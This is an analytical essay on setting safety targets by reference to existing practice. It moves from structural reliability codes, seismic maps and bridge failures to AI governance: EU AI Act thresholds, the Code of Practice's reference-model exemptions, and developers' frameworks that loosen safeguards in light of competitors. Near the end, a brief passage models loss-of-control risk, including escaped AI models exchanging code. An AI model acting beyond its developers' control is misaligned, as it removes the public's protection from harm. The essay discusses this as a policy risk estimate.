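Engineers have good reasons to make their models more accurate. Construction in the European Union uses about 3 tonnes of material per person each year, according to *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich. A model that counts strength which older models ignored lets designers use less material, but the resulting structures can be less safe even though the stated β is unchanged.

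Suppose the standard model in the worked example underestimates strength, so that a beam with a calculated mean resistance of 2.0 actually has a mean resistance of 2.2. The calculated β is 3.54, which corresponds to a failure probability of 20 in 100,000, but the true β is 4.04, which corresponds to about 3 in 100,000.

A more accurate model then replaces the standard one, and the target stays at 3.54. The designer can now see the extra 10 per cent and remove it.

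| | Calculated mean resistance | Real mean resistance | Stated failure probability | Real failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.0 | 2.2 | 20 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Refined model, same target | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20 in 100,000 | 20 in 100,000 |

The stated failure probability is now correct, but the actual probability has risen more than sevenfold. The beam is 9 per cent weaker, although both designs meet the code.

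This happens because the committee derived its target with the old model, whose error cancels only while engineers use the same model for old and new designs. To keep the old level of safety, the committee would have to recalculate β for the accepted designs with the refined model, which in this example would raise the target from 3.54 to 4.04. The higher target would look to the public like a stricter code, although the beams would be exactly as strong as before.

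Teichgräber finds that replacing standard models with advanced ones can have two counteracting effects on reliability, which code writers need to balance. In the example, a more accurate model should also reduce uncertainty about strength. If the coefficient of variation of the resistance fell from 0.10 to 0.075 while the mean stayed at 2.0, β would be 4.0, almost the same as before the change, because the beam would be weaker on average but its strength would be more predictable.

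That compensation lasts only while the partial factors stay the same. If the committee adjusted them to bring β back to 3.54 with the smaller uncertainty, the required mean resistance would fall to 1.86 and the failure probability would return to 20 in 100,000. Teichgräber therefore proposes adapting the partial factor method to account explicitly for hidden safety, and applies the approach to the Eurocode's wind and traffic load models. The aim is to save material without reducing overall reliability.

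The same problem can arise when engineers assess an old bridge. Proske suggests that they may take credit for implicit safety in existing structures. But if an assessor's refined model already includes that extra strength, halving the calculated failure probability to reflect Proske's average ratio of about 2 counts the same reserve twice.

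## Objections to taking a safety target from practice

A committee that avoids counting the same reserve twice can still be wrong to take its target from existing designs. Critics of calibration raise three objections. First, existing designs may be wasteful or unequally safe, and calibration may preserve both faults. Second, a target taken from them doesn't show how much harm is acceptable. Third, a good record with familiar designs is a poor guide to the safety of unfamiliar ones.

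### Waste and uneven safety

When the range of the reliability index β in past practice is as wide as the American one of 1979, a committee usually takes the middle as its target, whether or not the middle is sensible.

Much of the unevenness persists in modern codes. In *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, Köhler (2020) examined how well the Eurocodes differentiate reliability by the consequences of failure. Under these codes, engineers multiply unfavourable loads by 0.9 for farm buildings, 1.0 for ordinary buildings and 1.1 for concert halls. Köhler calculated β for steel, concrete and timber members with different mixes of permanent and variable load. Changing the mix moved β by about as much as the gap between CEN's targets for farm buildings and concert halls. A concert hall with an unfavourable mix of loads may therefore have a calculated β no higher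 than that of a farm building with a favourable mix.

Defenders of calibration can reply that the method reduces such differences, as it did with the three accepted designs in the worked example. But some of this improvement may not be real, because hidden safety differs between materials. Suppose two materials both have a real mean resistance of 2.2 times the mean load. The design model for the first is accurate and gives a β of 4.04. The model for the second leaves out a tenth of the strength, so engineers calculate a resistance of 2.0 and a β of 3.54. A committee that sees this gap and sets both to 3.8 will weaken designs in the first material and strengthen designs in the second. The two were equally safe before, at about 3 failures in 100,000. Afterwards the first has about 7 and the second about 1, although the buildings use as much material as before.

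The right β may also differ between structures. Extra strength costs much more in some structures than in others, and a society that wants to prevent as much harm as possible with a limited budget should buy more of it where it costs less. Deciding how much to buy requires information about costs and consequences, which calibration doesn't use.

### Targets derived from cost and risk to life

The main alternative to calibration is to work out which level of safety is worth paying for. The principle is to keep adding strength as long as the next addition costs less than the losses it is expected to prevent. These losses include rebuilding, damaged property, interrupted business and compensation for injuries and deaths. Köhler credits the engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz with formulating the problem generally enough for codes, and the international standard ISO 2394 includes the approach.

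Suppose raising the mean resistance in the worked example by 0.2 costs $1,000, and a failure would cost $10 million. Ignoring interest, the expected savings over 50 years are as follows.

| Increase in mean resistance | Expected saving, normal variables | Expected saving, lognormal variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 to 2.0 | $12,700 | $25,900 |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | $1,760 | $5,600 |
| 2.2 to 2.4 | $235 | $1,160 |
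| 2.4 to 2.6 | $32 | $240 |

If the variables are normally distributed, the committee should stop at 2.2, because the next step costs $1,000 and saves only $235. That design's β, 4.04, then becomes the target for similar structures.

The committee should go on to 2.4 if the variables are lognormal. An error in the distribution cancels in calibration to past practice, which compares two probabilities from the same model, but it remains here because the committee multiplies the failure probability by a sum of money. A committee that wants a target with an absolute meaning has to accept that the target depends more on its assumptions.

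Leaving out gross errors is a less serious problem. Köhler points out that the best design depends on how much the failure probability changes as strength increases, and hardly at all on the probability's absolute level. If gross errors caused another 50 failures in 100,000 at every level of strength, the savings in the table would stay the same. But if extra strength also helped some faulty buildings survive, each step would save more than the table shows, and the best design would be stronger.

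An economic optimum could still leave people in more danger than a society is willing to tolerate, so ISO 2394 adds a minimum level of safety based on what a society can pay to save one more life. Köhler reproduces the standard's estimates of this amount, which come from an index that combines national income with other measures of the quality of life. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, they are about $2.8 million for the United States, $712,000 for Brazil and $48,000 for Mali. These sums describe how much a country can spend on small reductions in risk, and Köhler stresses that they are not the value of a person's life.

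If a failure in the example would kill five people, going from 2.0 to 2.2 would cost about $1.1 million per life saved. The life-safety rule would require that step in the United States but not in Brazil. A committee that calibrates to past practice may accept designs that contain such a difference without ever having to defend it openly.

The JCSS table of targets for a one-year period applies the economic part of this reasoning.

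| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The failure probabilities range from about 1 in 1,000 at the top left to 1 in a million at the bottom right. The JCSS recommends a less demanding class for loads with very large uncertainty, such as earthquakes, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. This gives an economic reason for the low earthquake target in the American calibration of 1980. The JCSS also says that if a failure would cost more than about nine times as much as construction and the absolute loss would be large, a full analysis might show that the structure shouldn't be built at all, which calibration can't show.

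Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, finds that most codes do not deal directly with how much risk is acceptable. Their writers roughly assess the consequences of failure, assign the structure to a class and choose a reasonable minimum reliability, usually without considering the cost of safety explicitly.

### How independent the two routes are

The JCSS describes its values as "compatible with calibration studies and statistical observations". But the cost calculation and the calibration to past practice share some of their inputs, so a match between their targets is weaker evidence for either one than it would be if the two methods were independent.

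One shared input, the cost of failure, is hard to estimate directly. Köhler suggests inferring it from existing codes by assuming that current practice is optimal on average. He calls this assumption strong but reasonable, since codes are not strict enough to prevent necessary construction and society appears to accept the remaining risk.

In the example, a committee that already accepts a mean resistance of 2.0 could ask which failure costs would make 2.0 the best choice. With normal variables, any cost between about $0.8 million and $5.7 million would. If the committee picks $3 million and runs the calculation forwards, it is guaranteed to find that 2.0 is optimal, so the result doesn't support the old practice. The range of possible costs is also so wide that an accepted design is weak evidence of how much its builders valued avoiding a failure.

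The appeal to public acceptance is also weak because hardly anyone who enters an office building has seen its calculated failure probability, and people who use a building without knowing the risk haven't agreed to it.

Choosing a class in the JCSS table also takes judgement. For moderate consequences, moving from the normal to the large class for the cost of safety lowers β from 4.2 to 3.3 and raises the failure probability about fiftyfold. The JCSS describes these cost classes only qualitatively, so Köhler considers the choice of a value ambiguous. He reports that analysts who calibrate partial factors to an optimised target usually don't carry out the optimisation for the structures concerned. They assume moderate consequences and a normal cost of safety, and take 4.2 from the table.

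The second half of the JCSS claim, about statistical observations, is also hard to interpret. The JCSS target for ordinary buildings is about three times their worldwide collapse rate, but only the collapse rate includes failures due to human error, so the two numbers largely describe different events.

A cost calculation can still expose a questionable target, provided that the analyst estimates the costs independently of the code under examination. Köhler finds that CEN's one-year β target of 4.7 is inconsistent with existing attempts to derive targets from costs and life safety. It is also higher than the β of the Eurocode designs in his own case study, and he could find no documentation of how CEN arrived at it.

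### The 1 per cent goal in American earthquake design

American earthquake design appears to have an absolute target. Its design maps are based on a 1 per cent probability of collapse in 50 years, which corresponds to a β of 2.33. That collapse probability is about 140 times the failure probability at CEN's target for ordinary buildings, although CEN's figure is for single members under ordinary loads.

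The previous maps, in use since 1997, instead showed, for most of the country, the strength of shaking that had a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Engineers designed buildings to be unlikely to collapse in such shaking. If every building collapsed once shaking reached the mapped value, and never below it, all of them would have the same 2 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years.

Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) explain in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* that real buildings vary. They assumed that a building designed to the code has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in the shaking shown on the design map, a smaller chance in weaker shaking and a larger one in stronger shaking. They combined these chances with the probability of each level of shaking at a given site.

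The mapped shaking for stiff, low buildings was similar at a site near San Francisco and another near Memphis, at 1.38 and 1.29 times the acceleration of gravity. But the calculated probability of collapse in 50 years was 1.1 per cent near San Francisco and only 0.7 per cent near Memphis, mainly because the probability of shaking falls at different rates at the two sites as the shaking gets stronger. Where moderate shaking is much more common than the mapped shaking, an unusually weak building has more chances to collapse. Across the country, the collapse probabilities differed by almost a factor of four.

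Luco and colleagues then chose 1 per cent as a common target. They explain that it is a round number between the two examples and, more importantly, was roughly the average for western sites under the existing maps. They offer no calculation of deaths prevented or money saved. The target is therefore calibrated to past practice, even though it is worded as an absolute risk.

Setting the target at the western average required 4 per cent stronger design shaking at the San Francisco site but allowed a 19 per cent reduction at the Memphis site, where the calculated probability of collapse rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent. If Luco and colleagues had used the Memphis value as the target instead, Memphis would have kept its design values and much of the West would have needed stronger buildings. Either target would have made the risk uniform and relied on past practice.

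The assumed 10 per cent similarly came from a project that computed the collapse probabilities of several typical systems designed to the existing code. If the analysts had assumed 5 per cent, they would have calculated a lower western average. Calibrating to that average would have made the goal sound stricter, but western buildings would have had about the same average strength.

Luco, Garrett and Hayes (2012) report in *New "Risk-Targeted" Seismic Maps Introduced into Building Codes* that the new maps entered the 2012 edition of the International Building Code. The maps' 1 per cent goal doesn't apply near some major faults, including those in coastal California, where the maps cap the design shaking at a value based on the largest earthquakes experts expect from the fault. Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019) found in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses* that design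 values at such sites could be up to 30 per cent lower than the goal would require, and expected losses up to 40 per cent higher. They also found that an equal risk of collapse did not mean an equal risk of economic loss.

Stating the goal as a probability of collapse still exposed a difference between Memphis and San Francisco that the old maps did not show, and it gave the public a figure to argue about. Defenders of calibration can fairly reply that critics who want an absolute target tend to take its value from practice too. This reply doesn't show that 1 per cent is acceptable, and a committee that wants to claim it is needs a separate argument about harm.

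The maps also rely on one general curve for how buildings collapse. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015) warns that this may be unconservative where the geology differs greatly from the conditions behind the curve. A rule calibrated to past conditions can become unsafe when engineers apply it outside them, as bridge builders have repeatedly found.

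### Bridges that outgrew their record

In 1977, the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarises their findings on a group of major bridge failures: the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907), the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in the United States (1940) and several steel box-girder bridges around 1970. Each bridge was of a type that engineers had already built successfully.

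Sibly and Walker concluded that the designers had made the bridges as strong as accepted methods required. The bridges failed because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". In early bridges of each type, some effect had been too small to matter. As later designers built on a larger scale, the effect grew until it brought a bridge down.

The Dee Bridge shows how a good record can encourage this. Its builders joined cast-iron beams end to end and reinforced them with wrought-iron ties. Single castings were rarely longer than 9 metres, but the bridge's spans were almost 30 metres, the longest of their type. Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, quotes a historian's account of the case in American Scientist (2004). The government inspector disliked the design and, according to the historian, "virtually admitted" approving it because so many similar bridges seemed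 successful. The bridge collapsed the following year, just after workers had added gravel to its roadbed. According to Brady, the beams buckled sideways and twisted, and the ties added to the compression, although engineers had regarded them as a reserve of strength.

A simplified version of the worked example shows why the record contained so little warning. In it, designers keep the bending strength at twice the load for every span. Nobody calculates the resistance to sideways buckling, which is five times the load at a span of 20 metres and falls with the square of the span. The coefficients of variation are the same as before, and the numbers are invented.

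| Span | Calculated failures, from bending | Failures from the neglected buckling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 20 in 100,000 | fewer than 1 in a trillion |
| 30 m | 20 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 40 m | 20 in 100,000 | 14 in 100 |

A thousand successful bridges of up to 30 metres would not reveal the danger of buckling at 40 metres. The calculated β would be 3.54 at every length, because the calculation does not include buckling as a limit state.

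At Tacoma Narrows, the neglected effect was the movement of the deck in the wind. Nineteenth-century engineers knew about it because wind had destroyed several early suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and used stiffening trusses and diagonal stays to control the movement. These worked so well that, according to Sibly and Walker, later designers probably stopped thinking about aerodynamic failure. They gradually left out the trusses and stays and built lighter, narrower decks.

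The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed within months of opening, in a wind of 68 kilometres an hour, although investigators found that its design had followed the accepted practice of the time. Its main span was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and its deck weighed less than 9 tonnes per metre, compared with 46 tonnes for the New York bridge. The profession had already had warnings from several other suspension bridges, whose decks had moved in the wind, sometimes dangerously.

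Some of the other cases fit less well. Engineers had already built spans as long as any in the Tay Bridge, and the president of the court of inquiry called the bridge badly designed, built and maintained, so its collapse looks more like the result of gross error than of a new type of behaviour. The Quebec Bridge was on a new scale, but a royal commission also blamed poor organisation. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had recommended lengthening the main span from about 490 to 550 metres. Structure magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* adds that he reduced the design wind pressure from 56 to 30 pounds per square foot, although engineers had adopted the higher value after the Tay disaster. Wind did not cause the Quebec collapse, but the change shows how soon a profession can relax a rule learned from an accident.

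### The claimed 30-year cycle

The five dates are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that gaps of about 30 years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the reasons behind the previous generation's methods. They offered the timing only as "a point for discussion", and there are good reasons not to treat it as more than that.

Sibly and Walker chose their cases afterwards, from a much larger number of accidents, and had to judge which ones involved a new type of behaviour. The regular intervals are therefore less remarkable than they would be if they had fixed the list in advance. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists many failures between the dates of the supposed cycle, including the Silver Bridge over the Ohio River in 1967. The Second Narrows Bridge in Vancouver failed in 1958 and the Duplessis Bridge in Quebec in 1951. These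 may all have had familiar causes, but a slightly different selection rule could have produced a much less regular series.

The generational explanation also fits the last case poorly, because engineers had not had 30 years to forget the limits of steel box girders. Firth's *Learning from history* describes them as a relatively new technology that developed rapidly in the 1960s.

In 1993 Petroski used the cycle to predict that a major bridge would fail around 2000, most likely a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running directly to the towers. No completed cable-stayed bridge collapsed. He then proposed counting two footbridges instead, in Paris and London, which the authorities had closed because they swayed so much when they opened in 1999 and 2000. When the I-35W bridge collapsed in 2007, he told Discover, in *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, that the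 date "might still be in the range". Brady reports that Petroski later excluded that collapse because the bridge's undersized gusset plates were not a new type of behaviour. The cycle is too flexible to test if swaying footbridges or a collapse seven years late can count as the predicted failure.

The mechanism does not depend on the cycle. The two footbridges illustrate it, even though neither fell. People push slightly sideways as they walk, which had not mattered on shorter and stiffer bridges. On these two, the frequency of the push was close to the deck's natural frequency. Once the deck moved, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. Engineers had tested the Paris bridge before it opened by having 150 people dance to a beat meant to reveal such problems, but it still swayed on opening day.

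Building designers can also use a code beyond its original purpose. Part of Ronan Point, a London block of flats made from large concrete panels, collapsed in 1968. engineers.scot's *Structural design failures* explains that British designers had assessed such blocks with a code written mainly for beams and columns cast on site. The code did not cover important aspects of how to connect the panels.

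Defenders of calibration can reply that other methods would not have saved these structures. A committee that derived its target from costs would also have missed sideways buckling at the Dee Bridge unless someone had added it to the limit states. The objection therefore applies to any target β that engineers carry over to a new design. Similarly, the normal and lognormal committees' targets stopped agreeing when engineers applied them to a more variable material.

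Calibration treats past success as the reason to trust a design, which tempts engineers to trust familiar designs too much. Petroski argues that engineers take great care with something really new, and that failures tend to happen to structures they consider standard. If he is right, a series of small extensions to a standard design can be more dangerous than an obvious departure from it, because no single step seems large enough to make engineers recheck their assumptions. A committee can reduce the danger by stating the spans, materials and types of structure for which it derived a target, and by requiring a new analysis for anything outside those limits.

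Engineers can also act on warnings before anything collapses. The cables of many cable-stayed bridges began to vibrate as spans grew in the 1990s, and on one Chinese bridge they swung by as much as 1.2 metres. Engineers fitted dampers, which may be one reason the collapse Petroski predicted never came. But Petroski worried that these repairs had made bridge builders confident that they could fix any new vibration after it appeared.

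## AI thresholds set by reference to existing models and competitors

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, also release designs with little track record. Some of their safety rules compare each new model with existing ones.

These rules usually set a capability threshold, a level of AI capability at which a developer or a law requires a set of stronger safeguards. A typical rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises filters against dangerous use, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers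 a thief would need to run a copy.

Current practice can affect AI thresholds in three ways. Lawmakers may compare models to decide which ones to regulate. They may also accept a new model because it adds little or no risk beyond that of an existing one. A developer may look at a competitor's safeguards to decide how strong its own should be. A comparison that works well for choosing which models to examine may be a poor way to decide how much protection they need.

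### Marginal risk and its baselines

Many of these comparisons rely on marginal risk, the risk an AI model adds compared with a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the London-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), contrasts this with absolute risk, which is the total. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for estimating an absolute probability.

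Possible baselines include human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can change the result completely. Suppose a new model brings the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack to 2.0 per cent (all the figures are invented).

| Baseline | Chance of attack at the baseline | Risk added by the new model |
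|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 1.0% | 1.0 percentage points |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.2% | 0.8 |
| The company's previous model | 1.7% | 0.3 |
| A competitor's latest model | 1.9% | 0.1 |

A company could truthfully report any of the four numbers in the last column, although the absolute risk is the same in each row.

The 2023 baseline is fixed, but the last two are moving baselines, which a company updates as newer models appear. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

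That footnote matters because, with a moving baseline, the first model that could replace the specialist would reach the threshold, but a second model with the same abilities might not. A team that already had the first model would no longer need the specialist, so the second would add nothing.

### Which models the EU regulates most strictly

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition therefore depends on how a model compares with others, and it doesn't mention any particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a weapon.

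Such a definition is hard to apply, so the law adds a numerical threshold. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also decide to classify a model as having systemic risk, including after an alert from a scientific panel. It must amend the thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art".

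A provider can contest the presumption, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider must show that the model poses no systemic risk, not just that the risk is well controlled. The Commission has wide discretion in deciding which models count as "the most advanced", a standard that the article describes as deliberately broad because lawmakers expect it to evolve.

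Unless the Commission changes it, the 10²⁵ threshold will cover more and more models as developers train larger ones, while the definition covers only models near the frontier. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety guidance complained about this gap in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the guidance for about 5 to 15 providers, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to use its available tools, such as raising the threshold, making the presumption easier to contest, or basing the threshold partly on capabilities.

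If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ operations, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would no longer come under the presumption, although its abilities had not changed. The definition of high-impact capabilities can have the same effect. On a strict reading, a model could stop having such capabilities because its developer had released a better one. In July 2025, the experts named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

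The moving definition is defensible because regulators have few staff and understand the dangers of the newest models least. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making a toxin, it doesn't disappear when thirty other models have the same ability, and more people will then have access to it. The definition is a sensible way to decide which models regulators should examine first, but not to judge whether a model is dangerous.

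A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the JRC, proposes a more precise way to compare models. It combines scores from varied benchmarks using principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the few underlying scales that account for most of the differences between models. Regulators could then rank models by measured capability instead of training compute. They would still have to decide how far behind the leader a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced.

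### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Providers of the models that the EU regulates most strictly can choose to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though doing so is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. Signatories promise to release a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They write their own criteria for acceptability, usually as tiers of measurable capability, and must include a safety margin. The Code contains no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

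Signatories can do less work on a model that they consider "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". They make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the publication of the chapter on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for these models.
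- The signatory knows enough about the model, including its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models and for any model where the company has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model has to meet three conditions as well:

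- The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the two models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

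If a model qualifies, the company doesn't have to get an independent evaluation, give outside evaluators free access to the model after its release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also doesn't have to update that report every six months. The company must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, apply appropriate safeguards and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it left out.

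The provision therefore reduces scrutiny without openly allowing more risk. The reduced scrutiny could still matter, because outside evaluators are most likely to find a difference the company missed. Lightweight benchmarks may also fail to detect an ability that appears only in long tasks or when a user gives the model extra tools.

Under the first condition for a reference model, a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full assessment, unless there are other grounds to distrust it. This favors past practice, much as structural code committees do when they accept existing buildings, though some of these models had been on the market for only a few months.

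The Code's wording is ambiguous about whether a model that qualified by comparison can later serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, minor increases in risk could add up, because each model would be compared only with its predecessor. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes a similarly safe model as one that may have skipped parts of it. This suggests that such a model can't serve as a reference. But a company could argue that a model that used the Code's exemptions still completed the assessment as required. A sentence requiring every comparison to use a fully assessed model as the reference would settle the question.

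### Safeguards that depend on competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out their thresholds and safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company and date of framework | What the company considers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires |
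| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security levels |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophic scenario would occur without this particular model | If it would, the model doesn't reach the critical threshold |
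| Microsoft, February 2025 | What the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | The answer affects the capability level Microsoft assigns |
| Amazon, February 2025 | What the model adds to public research and existing tools | Only the excess counts towards the threshold |

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a model could reach a threshold and still get weaker safeguards because of what competitors do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare a model with others earlier, when deciding whether it has reached the threshold. Meta's definition, read literally, could have a strange result. If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either, so neither is strictly necessary for the attack and neither would reach Meta's critical threshold. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

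OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to confirm rigorously that the other developer had released such a model, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the comparison of security levels.

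Companies revise these documents often, and the table shows them as they stood in October 2025. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with government authorities. In October 2024 it widened this to the clause in the table, with a promise to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. It has replaced that clause since October 2025.

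Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had issued four more versions by July. The policy now has one column for what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the company plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which probably means security roughly at Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

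The old clause allowed an exception to a promise only if a competitor's behaviour triggered it, whereas the new policy makes the most demanding safeguards conditional from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February version, notes that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development, although it did not lower any existing safeguards. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

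The new policy also treats competitors' practices as a reason to strengthen safeguards. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. According to GovAI, it will also match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. The effect of comparing developers depends heavily on whether the comparison is with the most careful competitor or the least careful.

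A related exemption in the EU's Code frees signatories from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would have little reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. But the baseline moves, because more closed models can qualify each time someone releases a stronger open model. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether EU law allows the same reasoning for safeguards against misuse.

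### The developers' reasons

Developers defend these clauses by arguing that society should care about total risk, which no single company controls. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already created a serious danger, the extra risk from lowering Anthropic's safeguards would be "small". OpenAI wrote that another developer's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. Google DeepMind argued that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced" unless the whole industry adopts them.

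Anthropic's current policy describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but seems likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

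There are two arguments here. The first is that a safeguard is pointless if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, which evidence about attackers can test. The second is that even a useful safeguard can slow a company so much that it loses influence to less careful competitors. This argument depends on a forecast about the whole industry and on the assumption that the company making the forecast is one of the careful ones, which every developer has an incentive to believe about itself.

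Williams and colleagues add a commercial motive that none of the frameworks they studied stated openly. Safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps them when others don't may be at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues also note that a good safety record can attract customers, partners and staff.

### When total risk stays the same

To rely on the first argument, a company has to establish that a competitor's model has the dangerous capability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the company judged each of these correctly 80 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

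The accuracy of these judgements is unknown, but there are reasons to doubt that it is high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protection, and it applied the protection anyway. A competitor's capabilities are harder to judge, because companies use different tests and may exaggerate their results. They may also keep safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them from a model's behaviour. Overrating a competitor's capabilities and underrating its safeguards are both likely mistakes, and both favour weaker safeguards.

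Even if a company had perfect information, further conditions would have to hold. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three: attackers must know about the competitor's riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They find the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Sixty of them can find and run a competitor's unprotected model, while the other 40 know only a company's popular chatbot, which has strong safeguards, and get no help. If that company lowers its safeguards to match the competitor's, all 100 get help, an increase of two-thirds. The company's argument that matching the competitor adds no risk would be correct only if all 100 could already use the competitor's model and having both models was no more useful than having one.

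The developers' argument hardly applies to accidents, because nobody is looking for the most dangerous model. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice or encourages suicide, the harm grows with the number of users. A company that removes its safeguards therefore exposes its own users to harm, even if a competitor removed its safeguards first.

It is also weak for loss of control, where a model acts in ways that its developers can't stop. In Williams and colleagues' example, one risky model has a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, and a second could double the risk. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such event is 1.99 per cent with two models and 11.4 per cent with twelve. They warn that the real figure could be higher if escaped models interacted, for instance by exchanging code.

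A company's legal position may not follow its estimate of total risk either. Williams and colleagues compare the company to one of five asbestos mines that employed the same worker, where exposure at any two was enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable anyway. A company that recognised a danger, installed safeguards and later removed them would also find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

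### Two routes to weaker standards

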